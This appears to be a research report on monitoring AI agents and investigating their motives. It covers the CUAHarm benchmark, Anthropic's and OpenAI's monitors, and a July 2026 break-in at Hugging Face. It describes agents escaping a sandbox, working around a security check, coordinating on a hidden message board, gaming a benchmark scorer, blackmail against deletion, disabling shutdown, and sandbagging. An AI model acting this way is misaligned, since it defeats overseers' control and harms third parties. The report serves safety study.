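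An independent test of the same idea had less encouraging results. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CUAHarm, a benchmark that includes 52 malicious computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or leaking confidential data. Agents attempted each task in an isolated environment with a default limit of 15 steps. A monitor judged every step, and the any-step rule combined these judgments into a verdict on the task.

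As the monitor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an average detection rate of 72% across six agents. It detected about 90% of malicious requests that needed no complex work on the computer, such as writing fake news. Tian and colleagues then tried hierarchical summarization with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as both monitor and agent, and detection rose by 3.9 percentage points, or two more detections in 52 tasks. A September 2025 revision of the paper, which includes newer models, gives an average detection rate of 77% and a gain of up to 13% from summaries.

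The paper's 72% "accuracy" figure measures only the share of malicious tasks that the monitor flagged, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. The monitor also had to recognise a task as malicious even if the agent had refused to do it, so part of the score reflects the user's request rather than the agent's conduct.

| | Anthropic's validation | CUAHarm |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Interactions from real use and internal tests | 52 malicious tasks, each attempted in one short run |
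| Question | Does the summary match the original? | Does the monitor flag the malicious task? |
| Result | 96% accurate enough, 98% complete enough | 72% flagged, with 3.9 points more from summaries |
| No published figure for | Share of harmful users found | False alarms on harmless tasks |

The two results are compatible because a summary can be accurate without revealing that a task is malicious. In one CUAHarm task, the user told the agent to copy image files "stealthily" so that someone could later upload them without permission. A monitor flagged the task when it could see the agent's reasoning, but called the copying a legitimate file management operation when it could see only the commands. That was a fair description of the commands, but it omitted their purpose.

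Access to reasoning usually helped. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet monitored agents based on the same model, its detection rate was 75.0% with the reasoning and 63.9% without it. However, the monitors that saw the reasoning also received the user's instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from each. Reasoning sometimes misled the monitor. In a task to overheat a computer's processor and make it shut down, the monitor that saw the reasoning decided the agent was running a legitimate stress test, while the monitor that didn't see it flagged the task.

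CUAHarm also gives hierarchical summaries little chance to help. Each task is a single run with one aim, so there is no pattern across runs to find. Its results are a reason for caution about using summaries to judge a single run, but they are weak evidence about how well summaries detect click farms and other campaigns.

### From customers to the company's own agents

Anthropic has since applied hierarchical summarization to agents that work for its own staff, where the main concern is what the agent does rather than what the user wants. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview describes two monitors that use Claude Opus 4.6 to read records after the agent has acted.

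One monitor reads only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, and covers all such output from the agent software that most internal users use most often. The other also reads the prompts, but covers only a 25% sample of the relevant interactions from that software. Anthropic points out that most transcripts contain many actions, so even this sample covers most of the prompts. Because the first monitor doesn't read the prompts, it has less of the information that a reviewer needs to judge scope.

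The monitor that reads only output flagged 72% of synthetic reasoning texts written to contain misaligned plans, and 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic. In some of the texts it missed, the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it, similar to the agent that wrote the password into a draft and deleted it before sending. No harmful action followed in such cases, but a reviewer who wants to understand the agent's reasoning might still want to see them.

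The system uses hierarchical summarization after these monitors flag interactions. For the monitor that also reads prompts, a second stage discards 95% of the flags as less important or likely false alarms. The system then sends a researcher about 30 transcript summaries a week. At the monitor's current flag rate of 1%, about 5 in 10,000 monitored interactions would remain after this filter, before any further selection.

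To test the second stage, Anthropic added five transcripts from an internal exercise to one day's traffic. The second stage surfaced four of them, but five transcripts are too few to estimate a detection rate. Anthropic acknowledges that it regularly changes the filters without measuring how many more harmful transcripts they then miss.

During the model's internal deployment, the system surfaced several of the most dangerous actions, as well as some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. It failed to surface two incidents in which the agent accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the second stage didn't pass them on to the reviewer, probably because the company chose to have it prioritise conduct that could lead to a catastrophe.

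Monitoring can also detect behaviour that pre-release tests miss. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to introduce bugs into code under particular conditions. An audit of the model didn't find this behaviour, but monitoring did.

The system's basic design had apparently changed little by August 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the same two monitors, again covering all reasoning from common agent software. At the end of that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

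### Why long transcripts are harder

Reading the whole run helped the monitor in HINTBench, but this approach becomes less reliable when transcripts are very long. Martin and Roger note in *Classifier Context Rot* (2026) that coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while benchmarks for monitors rarely include any longer than 100,000.

Martin and Roger tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 on transcripts in which a coding agent takes a subtly dangerous action. The models missed these actions 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. These multiples depend on each model's miss rate on the original transcripts. A model that missed 1% of the actions there would miss 2% to 30% in the longer transcripts, while one that already missed 10% could get at most ten times worse. The results are most informative for comparing the same model on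 short and long transcripts, because Martin and Roger adjusted each model's instructions separately to keep false alarms below 2% but did not measure the exact false alarm rates.

Several changes helped, but none solved the problem. Reminding the monitor after each tool call to look for dangerous actions helped it find obvious cases, but not subtle ones in a harder version of the test. Detection also improved when the monitor checked a run at several points, and usually when it reasoned longer before answering. Training an older model, GPT-4.1, on shorter monitoring tasks improved its results on similar tasks but helped little or not at all on the harder ones. Martin and Roger still expect that better training could help.

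Anthropic found a similar effect in its own system. On 20 difficult cases, its current monitor's detection rate fell from 87% to 63% after 200,000 tokens of harmless activity. On a set of internal cases, the same monitor detected 87% with either 200,000 or 400,000 tokens of harmless activity. The company runs the monitor many times during a transcript, which should reduce the problem because some checks will come soon after a dangerous action.

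Hierarchical summarization avoids putting a user's entire history into one prompt, but the model that summarizes a single interaction may still have to read hundreds of thousands of tokens. In their validation, Sumers and colleagues report no separate accuracy rate for these longest interactions, where omissions seem most likely.

### OpenAI's monitoring of whole runs

OpenAI responded to a similar problem in 2026 by building a monitor that can interrupt an agent while it works. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known geometry conjecture, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. During limited use by staff, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests hadn't anticipated, and the company suspended access.

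In one case, staff asked the model to improve the training of a small language model on a public benchmark and to post its results only to the company's internal Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then published its work. Someone who saw only the submission would think it was an ordinary contribution to a public project. A reviewer would need the original instruction to see that it was out of scope.

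In another case, the model noticed that other systems had successful private solutions to its problem and tried to obtain them from the evaluation's servers. A security check blocked its first attempt, and it worked around the check. OpenAI presents this as a harmful sequence of steps that each looked acceptable, much like Dhodapkar and Pishori's safety drift. But the model had told the user, and stated in its reasoning, that it was avoiding the check. A monitor that could read those statements might have recognised the problem at that step.

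The new monitor reads the whole run as it develops and looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the record and lets the agent continue if the alarm was false. This makes the user the first reviewer. Users know best what they asked for, but they also want the task finished, which may make them lenient.

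A monitor can read a whole run without judging everything in it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which uses synthetic records, distinguishes a monitor that reads the entire conversation so far from one that reads the same material but rates only the agent's actions. In the report-email example, the second monitor could use the password in the notes as context without treating the company's badly kept file as the agent's misconduct.

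To test its safeguards, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of environments where it had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It gives no detection rate, number of cases or false-alarm rate, and notes that the model might not repeat the same misconduct in a rerun. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, so the lack of serious circumvention since then can't be attributed to the monitor alone.

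The severity ratings are open to question too. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other machines under its owner's account without a good reason and tried to get into other employees' machines. In another, it ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Rating that case as low severity makes sense if the rating measures damage, but not if it measures the agent's conduct, because the agent avoided doing harm only by luck.

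### What a summary drops or renames

Summaries are useful because they omit detail, but any rule about what to omit can remove evidence. *Hodoscope* (2026), which presents a method for finding misbehaviour by AI agents without defining the misbehaviour in advance, publishes its summary instructions. For each action, a language model writes about ten words on what the agent did and about ten more, beginning with "For", on its likely motivation. The model must use generic phrases, so that the same action in two software projects gets nearly the same description. It must not summarise the content of successful outputs, such as lines of code or search results.

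These rules make it easier to compare thousands of actions. They would work badly on the report email, as these invented summaries in the same format show:

| Tool call | Summary | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Read the notes | Read a project notes file. For gathering material for a report. | The notes contained a password |
| Wrote report.txt | Created a report document. For summarising the week's work. | The agent copied the password into it |
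| Sent the email | Emailed a report to the project contact. For delivering the finished work. | The contact works for a supplier |

Every summary in the table is true, but none would give a reviewer a reason to look further. A model writing a usage summary from them couldn't recover the password, however capable it was.

*Hodoscope* requires summaries to make clear when an action failed, for example by saying that the agent "attempted" it. Reviewers could then tell a blocked email to Pat from a delivered one.

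The line about motivation can cause a different problem by making a guess part of the record. "For delivering the finished work" fits both the thorough agent and the helpful agent. Anthropic's interaction summaries also include the user's intent, which the model has to infer. A reviewer should treat such a line as a hypothesis and look for the instruction or reasoning that supports it. Mistakes by AI analysts also affected the investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, described later.

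Citations let a reviewer check a summary's claims. Suppose a usage summary for the report-email campaign stated that an agent had sent Pat passwords in five reports. The reviewer could open the five runs, find the calls that wrote the reports and see whether the text contained passwords. Links to the emails alone wouldn't be enough, since the emails only name an attachment. The summary should link to each call that supports the claim, with its arguments and result, and the company has to keep those records for at least as long as it keeps the summaries.

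Links help less when the summary omits the harm, because no claim leads reviewers to it. Anthropic's reviewers also read a random sample of interactions in addition to the cited ones, which offers some protection, mainly against common problems. If 5 of a user's 300 interactions contained a leak, a random sample of 20 would have only a 29% chance of including one. If 100 of them did, the sample would almost certainly include several.

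Searching the raw records is a better way to find rare events, at least when a reviewer knows what to search for. Anthropic did something similar to check the monitors and automated scorers it used while training and testing Mythos Preview. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose by random sampling, text searches and other methods that didn't depend on a model's scores. They found few important cases that the automated systems had missed. In the report-email example, a search of outgoing attachments for the server's password would find the leak even if every summary had described the email as routine.

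## Tests of why an agent acted

A text search can find the password in the report email, but it can't show why the agent put it there. To find out, reviewers can read the agent's reasoning, trace its action to earlier inputs, rerun the task with something changed, or examine the model's internal states. What the company should do next depends on the agent's reason. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of an agent that deletes the code that monitors it. If the agent was only confused, perhaps while trying to make the system faster, a filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. But an agent that meant to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter.

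The post calls this kind of follow-up "model forensics". It distinguishes misalignment, in which the system knowingly violated the user's intent, from a mistake, in which it caused harm without realising. This distinction is coarser than the Model Penal Code's grades of fault. An agent that noticed the notes might contain secrets but sent them unchecked was reckless, and it fits neither category well.

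### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Reviewers usually start with the chain of thought, because no other part of the record is likely to state a reason. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats it as a source of hypotheses that still need testing. Without the chain of thought, a reviewer may never think of the right explanation. Even a monitor that correctly answered any yes-or-no question about the agent would then be of limited use, because the reviewer wouldn't know what to ask.

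Written reasoning often leaves out what influenced a decision, as in the hint experiment that Summerfield and colleagues described in 2025. It can also contradict the decision that follows it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 played 150 hands of poker and wrote down its chance of winning, the odds on offer, the rule for comparing them and its decision. In one typical error, it got both numbers and the rule right, then followed phrases such as "a weak hand" instead. A reader could spot the contradiction because the model had to state its rule, which agents rarely do in ordinary transcripts.

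Researchers can test whether a line of reasoning affected what an agent did. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026), in *Why did my model do that?*, gave the DeepSeek R1 model an easy maths test. The files included a note from a "previous instance" of the model, which had made the questions easy so that nobody could properly assess models for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. It often reasoned that it was the same model and should act consistently. When the note came from a whistleblowing developer, the rate fell to 7.4%. Concealment also fell, though by less, when the researchers repeatedly removed sentences about the note's source from R1's reasoning and let it continue, so in this case the written reasoning did reflect part of the cause.

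An agent's later explanations of its actions deserve less trust. In another of Singh and colleagues' tests, Kimi K2 Thinking often read a file containing the answer to a puzzle instead of solving it. It called this conduct legitimate 80% of the time when asked about it in the same conversation, but never when given the same record in the role of an outside observer.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, was harder to monitor. Harder-to-read reasoning would give reviewers fewer hypotheses about motive, as well as fewer warnings. METR also used chains of thought in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, described later. In the report-email example, the line "Pat will need the server login" would be a good reason to test whether the agent wanted Pat to have access, but the absence of such a line would be weak evidence that it didn't.

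### Tracing an action to earlier inputs

Attribution methods look for the earlier part of a run that led to an action. Chen, Sun and colleagues published a benchmark for these methods in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (August 2026). Its 1,351 runs come from existing agent tests. The agent took an action that served the user's task in 409 runs, took an unsafe action in 532, and refused in 410.

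Chen and colleagues divide each run into components, such as a user message, a reply, or a tool call with its result. They use a language model to help identify the action to explain and choose exactly one earlier component as its primary cause. For some unsafe actions, they also list the components that passed on an attacker's influence and those that helped carry out the action. A program checks that causes come before effects, and then a language model checks the labels against the definitions. Labels that fail go through another round of labeling. They also claim human review, but their account of the checks doesn't include any.

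The benchmark compares two simple methods, which both use the probability that a language model gives to the recorded action y. Incremental attribution reveals the components in order and credits each one with the rise in probability when it appears:

score(cᵢ) = log p(y | c₁, …, cᵢ) − log p(y | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

Leave-one-out attribution starts with the whole history, removes one component, and credits it with the fall, averaged over the tokens in y:

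score(cᵢ) = [log p(y | full history) − log p(y | history without cᵢ)] / (tokens in y)

The table gives the share of runs in which each method ranked the labelled cause first. The last two figures in the bottom row are calculated from the published results.

| Action to explain | Incremental | Leave-one-out | Leave-one-out, cause just before the action | Leave-one-out, cause further back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
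| Served the task | 62% | 37% | 100% | 12% |
| Unsafe | 34% | 54% | 85% | 37% |
| Refusal | 15% | 70% | 95% | 45% |
| All | 37% | 54% | 92% | 30% |

These results are weak. Always picking the component just before the action would have been right in 38% of runs, slightly more often than incremental attribution. The perfect score in the first row comes from runs in which almost nothing but the user's instruction came before the action. Depending on the source of the runs, the three highest-ranked steps from leave-one-out included, on average, 64–90% of the steps that carried out an unsafe action, but only 21–29% of those that passed on an attacker's influence.

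Distant causes are hard to find partly because later steps can repeat their content. Suppose a reviewer wants to find what caused the agent's email to Pat. Deleting the notes from the history would probably barely change the email's probability, since the call that wrote the report contains the same text. Tracing the call that wrote the password into report.txt would be more useful.

Even a perfect method would trace the password to the notes for both the thorough agent and the helpful agent. Attribution can show that an agent followed a stranger's web page instead of its user, which matters for responsibility, but it can't show what the agent was trying to achieve. The labels are also open to argument, and Chen and colleagues accept that some runs have other plausible explanations.

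### Changing one thing at a time

Reruns can test a motive more directly, as in Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition of intent. Singh and colleagues asked the Kimi K2.5 model to improve an email seeking investment in a company. In the company's files, the model found a legal review showing that the main client used the product to monitor and target a population. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the review with mundane content, the model never added a warning, so the warnings were a response to the review's contents.

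The researchers then changed only the recipient. The model warned the company's board in 88% of runs, new investors in 65%, a reporter in 29% and a landlord in 11%. Singh and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that its warnings served to protect the recipient rather than to spread the truth widely. But the rate fell only to 54% when they changed the review to say that investors faced no risk, and it fell to 35% when they changed the surveillance from people to vehicles. From these reruns together, they conclude that ethical concerns about the surveillance were the main motive and that protecting investors was one of several smaller ones.

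How often the model gave a reason was a poor guide to how much that reason mattered. In notes justifying its edits, the model mentioned investor protection every time and ethical concerns 84% of the time, but removing the ethical problem had the larger effect.

One factor can also mask the effect of another. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden by itself lowered the warning rate only slightly, from 65% to 59%. After the researchers removed the other main reasons for a warning, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. A reviewer who had tested only the change of country would have wrongly dismissed country as a factor.

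Another case shows how to turn a suspected motive into predictions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a coding task in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic error check to a library and then save its work to the project. The library already contained many errors, so the new check blocked the save. In 13% of runs, Kimi bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, sometimes after remarking that fixing them would be a lot of work.

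Kimi cheated less when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. If it had thought the user didn't want the errors fixed, it should sometimes have recommended leaving them when asked about the task as an outsider, but it never did. The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. They expected an agent that knew this to choose a narrow review that would miss the workaround, but Kimi didn't choose the narrow review more often after cheating.

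There is fairly good evidence that Kimi was lazy, but weaker evidence that it wasn't knowingly defying the user. Kimi may have found the choice confusing, recognised a test, or been willing to cheat but not to hide it. *Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the post, leaves this question open for similar reasons. The paper studies six such test environments and relies on agreement between independent experiments, because nobody knows the true motive in any of them.

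### Alarming conduct with a milder explanation

The post lists ten cases in which researchers found a less alarming explanation for worrying conduct. Six of them are in the table.

| Conduct | Alarming reading | Milder explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results after receiving planted defamatory material about Anthropic | Deception | It took the material for an attack, and its training had taught it to ignore attacks | Anthropic's study of how the model interpreted the situation |
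| Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who were about to delete it | Self-preservation | The prompt told it to consider what its situation meant for its goals | Without that instruction, blackmail fell from 86% to 18% |
| Models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism | Self-preservation | They were unsure whether finishing or shutting down came first | The conduct stopped when the instructions put shutdown first |
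| Gemini 3 Pro broke an order to use only one tool | Deliberate deception | It didn't know what to do when the tool failed | The conduct stopped when the instructions covered that case |
| Kimi K2 Thinking copied test answers into a prompt it was supposed to improve | Reward hacking | Poor judgement | It stopped when it had to note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this |
| DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly in a maths test | Avoiding the consequences of a high score | It read a warning about high scores as an instruction to do badly | Its reasoning, and reruns with clearer documents |

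The evidence for these explanations varies in strength. The blackmail result is a large, measured change, though 18% is still a high rate. In the Opus 4.5 case, the post gives Anthropic's explanation but no rerun that distinguishes it from deception. A reviewer could plant equally damaging material about an unrelated company and see whether the model still invents results. Even if Anthropic's explanation is right, the model would have misinformed a user who wanted to know what the search found.

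In the shutdown and Gemini cases, confusion may not be the only explanation for why clearer instructions changed the agents' behavior. An agent that knowingly exploits an unclear rule might also stop when the rule becomes explicit. The list also can't be used to estimate how often alarming conduct is innocent, since the post's cases were chosen to show that it can be.

### Can these methods clear a guilty model?

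The R1 case comes from Singh and colleagues, whose earlier post drew an objection that applies to much of this work. In that post's maths test, documents warned that a model scoring above 50% in arithmetic would not be deployed and would lose its knowledge of arithmetic. Both R1 and OpenAI's o3 sometimes sandbagged, meaning they did badly on purpose. Both models stopped after two changes meant to remove ambiguity, neither of which told them to do their best. The post concluded that unclear instructions fully explained the sandbagging.

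A commenter named Bronson, who had worked on an earlier study of o3, disagreed. In that study, o3 sandbagged when a high score threatened its deployment or knowledge, but not when the score had other consequences. Singh and colleagues replied that the prompt began by saying the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, so a warning against deployment contradicted the prompt in a way the other consequences didn't. Bronson then shared results from prompts without that sentence. o3 still sandbagged under many of them when its deployment or knowledge was at stake, and it didn't sandbag significantly for the other consequences under any of them. Singh and colleagues accepted that this answered their objection. They had already said they regretted the wording of their conclusion about o3, but they remained confident about R1.

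Bronson also argued that researchers can almost always find some change that makes misconduct disappear, and that models are good at persuading themselves that the user wanted the misconduct. Singh and colleagues replied that they had designed their changes to remove confusion in R1, then applied them to o3 without searching for a favourable result. That is a fair defence of their procedure but not of the claim about o3, because two clean-looking reruns had missed a pattern that a wider set of tests found.

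Another commenter posted notes in which Claude Opus 4.6 pointed out that all of the post's investigations had ended in a less alarming explanation. Without a confirmed case of scheming, nobody can tell whether investigators using these methods would detect it or wrongly settle on a harmless explanation. One remedy is to practise on models with known faults. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess when asked. However, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves readable traces in a model's internal states. Planted faults may therefore be easier to find than motives that develop in ordinary training.

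### The report email under changed conditions

A reviewer could apply the same approach to the report email. Here, an accident means the agent didn't recognise the password and had little reason to. Carelessness means it could have recognised the problem but didn't check, and purpose means it wanted Pat to have the password. The table gives predictions for an invented test in which the reviewer reruns the original task and three changed versions many times.

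| Change | If it was an accident | If it was carelessness | If it was on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the password in the notes with a harmless line | Sends the report and looks no further | Sends the report and looks no further | May search for the login elsewhere or offer to send it separately |
| Send the report to an outside accountant who has no use for the server | Leaks about as often | Leaks about as often | Leaks much less often |
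| Add the rule "Never send passwords outside the company" | Leaks nearly as often, since it still doesn't recognise the password | Leaks much less often, because it now checks | Stops, or looks for a way around the rule |

Changing the recipient is the best way to separate purpose from the other two explanations. But if the reviewer replaces Pat with an accountant, the agent might withhold the password only because it is more careful with accountants. The reviewer should therefore also try a second supplier who works on the server. If the agent leaks the password to Pat and the second supplier but not to the accountant, it probably included the password because the recipient could use it.

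The explicit rule helps to separate accident from carelessness but is poor at separating carelessness from purpose. A helpful agent that hadn't known the rule might obey it at once. If the agent read the rule and then disguised the password or split it across two emails, that would be strong evidence of purpose, and of misalignment in the sense used in the forensics post.

One rerun of each version would prove very little, because the same agent can behave differently each time. Suppose the agent leaks the password in 30% of reruns of the original task. If the rule had no effect, a single rerun with the rule would still have a 70% chance of producing no leak, but the chance of no leaks in ten reruns would be only about 3%. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more reruns. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level, the reviewer would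 need about 120 reruns of each version.

The position of the added sentence matters too. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), seven models chose between small immediate rewards and larger later ones. Measured impatience was 4.5 times as high when a sentence putting them under pressure came as a follow-up in an existing conversation as when it came in a fresh one. Three of the seven didn't respond to the sentence at all in fresh conversations. A reviewer who adds the password rule should therefore test it in more than one position, keep the position fixed within each set of reruns, and use the model that leaked the password.

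These tests are possible only if the company has kept enough to recreate the run. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the full message history and a copy of the file system as the minimum. Outside services are harder to restore, and the post suggests using a language model to simulate their replies. For the report email, a simulated mail server would also keep the reruns from sending Pat the password 120 more times.

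### What internal states add

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each producing long lists of numbers called internal states. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested whether these states contain evidence of harm that guard models' verdicts don't reflect. They used pairs of runs with the same messages and final action. The only difference was that one run's description of the tool the agent called lacked some information, which made the call unsafe.

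The guards' own scores were no better than chance at picking the unsafe run. Jiao and Anderson then calculated the average difference between the models' internal states for safe and unsafe runs and used it to rank other pairs. This picked the unsafe run up to 94% of the time in guard models and up to 98% in general-purpose models. When they made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, the ranking's accuracy fell to near chance, as it should have.

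They built a monitor called TACIT on this finding. In its simplest form, it calculates

P(unsafe) = σ(u · x + c)

where x is the internal state at one layer, u and c are weights learned from labelled runs, and σ converts the result into a probability. On six benchmarks, the best version scored 86.2 out of 100 on a measure that gives safe and unsafe runs equal weight, compared with 62.3 for the best existing guard. That version had trained on other runs from the same benchmarks. When Jiao and Anderson tested it on benchmarks that it hadn't trained on, the gap shrank to 65.7 against 61.1, so a company with unfamiliar tasks should expect a much smaller benefit.

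TACIT uses the internal states of a separate model that processes the transcript, not those of the agent that acted. It may therefore help detect that the report email was harmful, but it provides no evidence about why the agent sent it. The thorough agent and the helpful agent could make identical tool calls, and if the transcripts omitted their reasoning, TACIT would give both runs the same score.

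To learn about motive this way, researchers would need to examine the agent's own states while it wrote the report, which requires access to the model. Even that might not produce a single answer. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that one part of a model could drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. In that case, a reviewer could find a sign that the agent recognised the password and still not know whether that recognition influenced what it wrote.

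## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in, reconstructed by its investigators

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators faced the same questions as the reviewer in the report-email example, but with more than a million log entries instead of six operations. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, each reconstructed the events from different records. Their accounts mostly agree on what the agents did, but differ on who the attacker was and what its goal was.

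### How the break-in happened

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the incident to a test of hacking ability. From July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs are impossible to break into in the intended way.

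OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many noticed traces of the others in a shared software repository. On the evening of July 8, one agent began using the repository as a message board, and others soon joined. They looked for ways to make the benchmark's scorer pass impossible tasks. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and on July 11 hundreds of agents joined an attack on the company's systems. Many agents stopped running early on July 12, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. The agents had reached internal systems, but the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym.

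At first, neither company knew it was seeing only part of a larger incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system" and said the company didn't know which model the agent system used. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls this "the victim's view". OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day without realising its own agents were responsible.

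According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered the attack on its software repository on July 19 and linked it to the hacking tests. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials that had turned up in its investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised from the shared credentials that both companies were investigating the same incident.

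### Hugging Face's 17,600 actions

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had taken over and used as a base. It matched the logged activity to commands and evaluation submissions, then compared it with its own platform's logs. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of the resulting timeline, which groups about 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters. The summary doesn't define a cluster, but clusters average just under three actions, so most are probably closer to a step or a short episode than to a phase of the attack.

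Above the clusters, Hugging Face divided the campaign into two stages. In the first, the agents reached their outside base through other organisations' infrastructure, and in the second they used it to enter Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a company blog post, also breaks the actions down by day:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
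| July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up a base |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's systems |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

The grouping shows a quiet day of searching followed by a day with 44% of all the actions. Someone reading individual commands would have struggled to see this pattern, or to tell the activity that mattered from the decoys that Hugging Face says were also in the log.

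Hugging Face used AI agents to build the timeline, list the credentials involved and decode messages, and says this took hours instead of days. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that appeared once the analysts decoded the intruding agents' messages. A text search like the one suggested for the report email can therefore miss an encoded password. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face's warning that AI agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

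Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing the attack commands. The safeguards judged the commands at the operation level, without their purpose, so they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, which it ran on its own machines.

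According to noze, several security tools raised alerts during the attack, but Hugging Face didn't give them enough weight or combine them into one picture at the time. Hugging Face had earlier said that correlating such signals revealed the compromise. Both accounts can be true if it connected the alerts only after the agents had spread.

Hugging Face's record is detailed, but it probably contains only a small part of what the agents did. If about 700 agents took part, the 17,600 recorded actions average about 25 per agent, while the transcripts OpenAI kept often ran to many millions of tokens. The agents did much of their planning on OpenAI's side, on the message board and in their reasoning.

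### From 1.2 million entries to joint projects

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research studied that side of the incident over six days at OpenAI's offices. The part of the repository that agents had used as a message board contained about 20 million files and folders. Agents began their messages with "zz" because the repository listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put those messages first. About 1.2 million entries began with "zz". An OpenAI researcher helped the team examine the other 18.8 million, which didn't look like deliberate communication.

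Most of the 1.2 million entries weren't separate messages either. Agents shared files by splitting them into hundreds or thousands of pieces, and about 1.05 million entries were pieces of 5,855 files. After joining the pieces, Wijk and colleagues counted over 70,000 distinct messages and files. Counting every entry as an act of communication would therefore overstate the total by a factor of about 17. The 70,000 figure is approximate too. The report puts the number of messages other than files at about 63,000, but the categories in its table add up to nearly 71,000.

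The investigators had AI agents write rules that sorted the messages by common openings, such as "zzASK" for a question. For July 7 to 13, the rules identified 37,386 messages that shared information or ideas, 19,261 questions or requests, 6,716 results, 3,810 messages about coordination and 3,115 automated logs. These categories describe a message's form but not its purpose, so a question might be about the intended solution to a task or about how to break into Hugging Face.

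The investigators needed the transcripts to find the agents' purpose. In each stretch of a transcript, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, picked out the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read, and summarised what they meant in context. An AI agent then drew up 56 categories of work, and another OpenAI model assigned each message to one of them. This covered about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, which is more than the board held. The difference is probably due in part to messages that agents tried but failed to post. A reviewer studying what agents communicated would have to exclude those attempts, but they are evidence of what the agents were trying to do.

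The investigators grouped the 56 categories into a few larger projects. They combined attempts to alter records with attempts to trick the scorer, because the classifier was poor at distinguishing them. By July 10, most messages were about three ways of getting a pass on an impossible task: replacing the test program with an easier one, altering the records, and interfering with the grading. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. By the afternoon of July 11, about 60% of the messages and files on the board related to the attack, as did about 90% of the messages classified as highly important.

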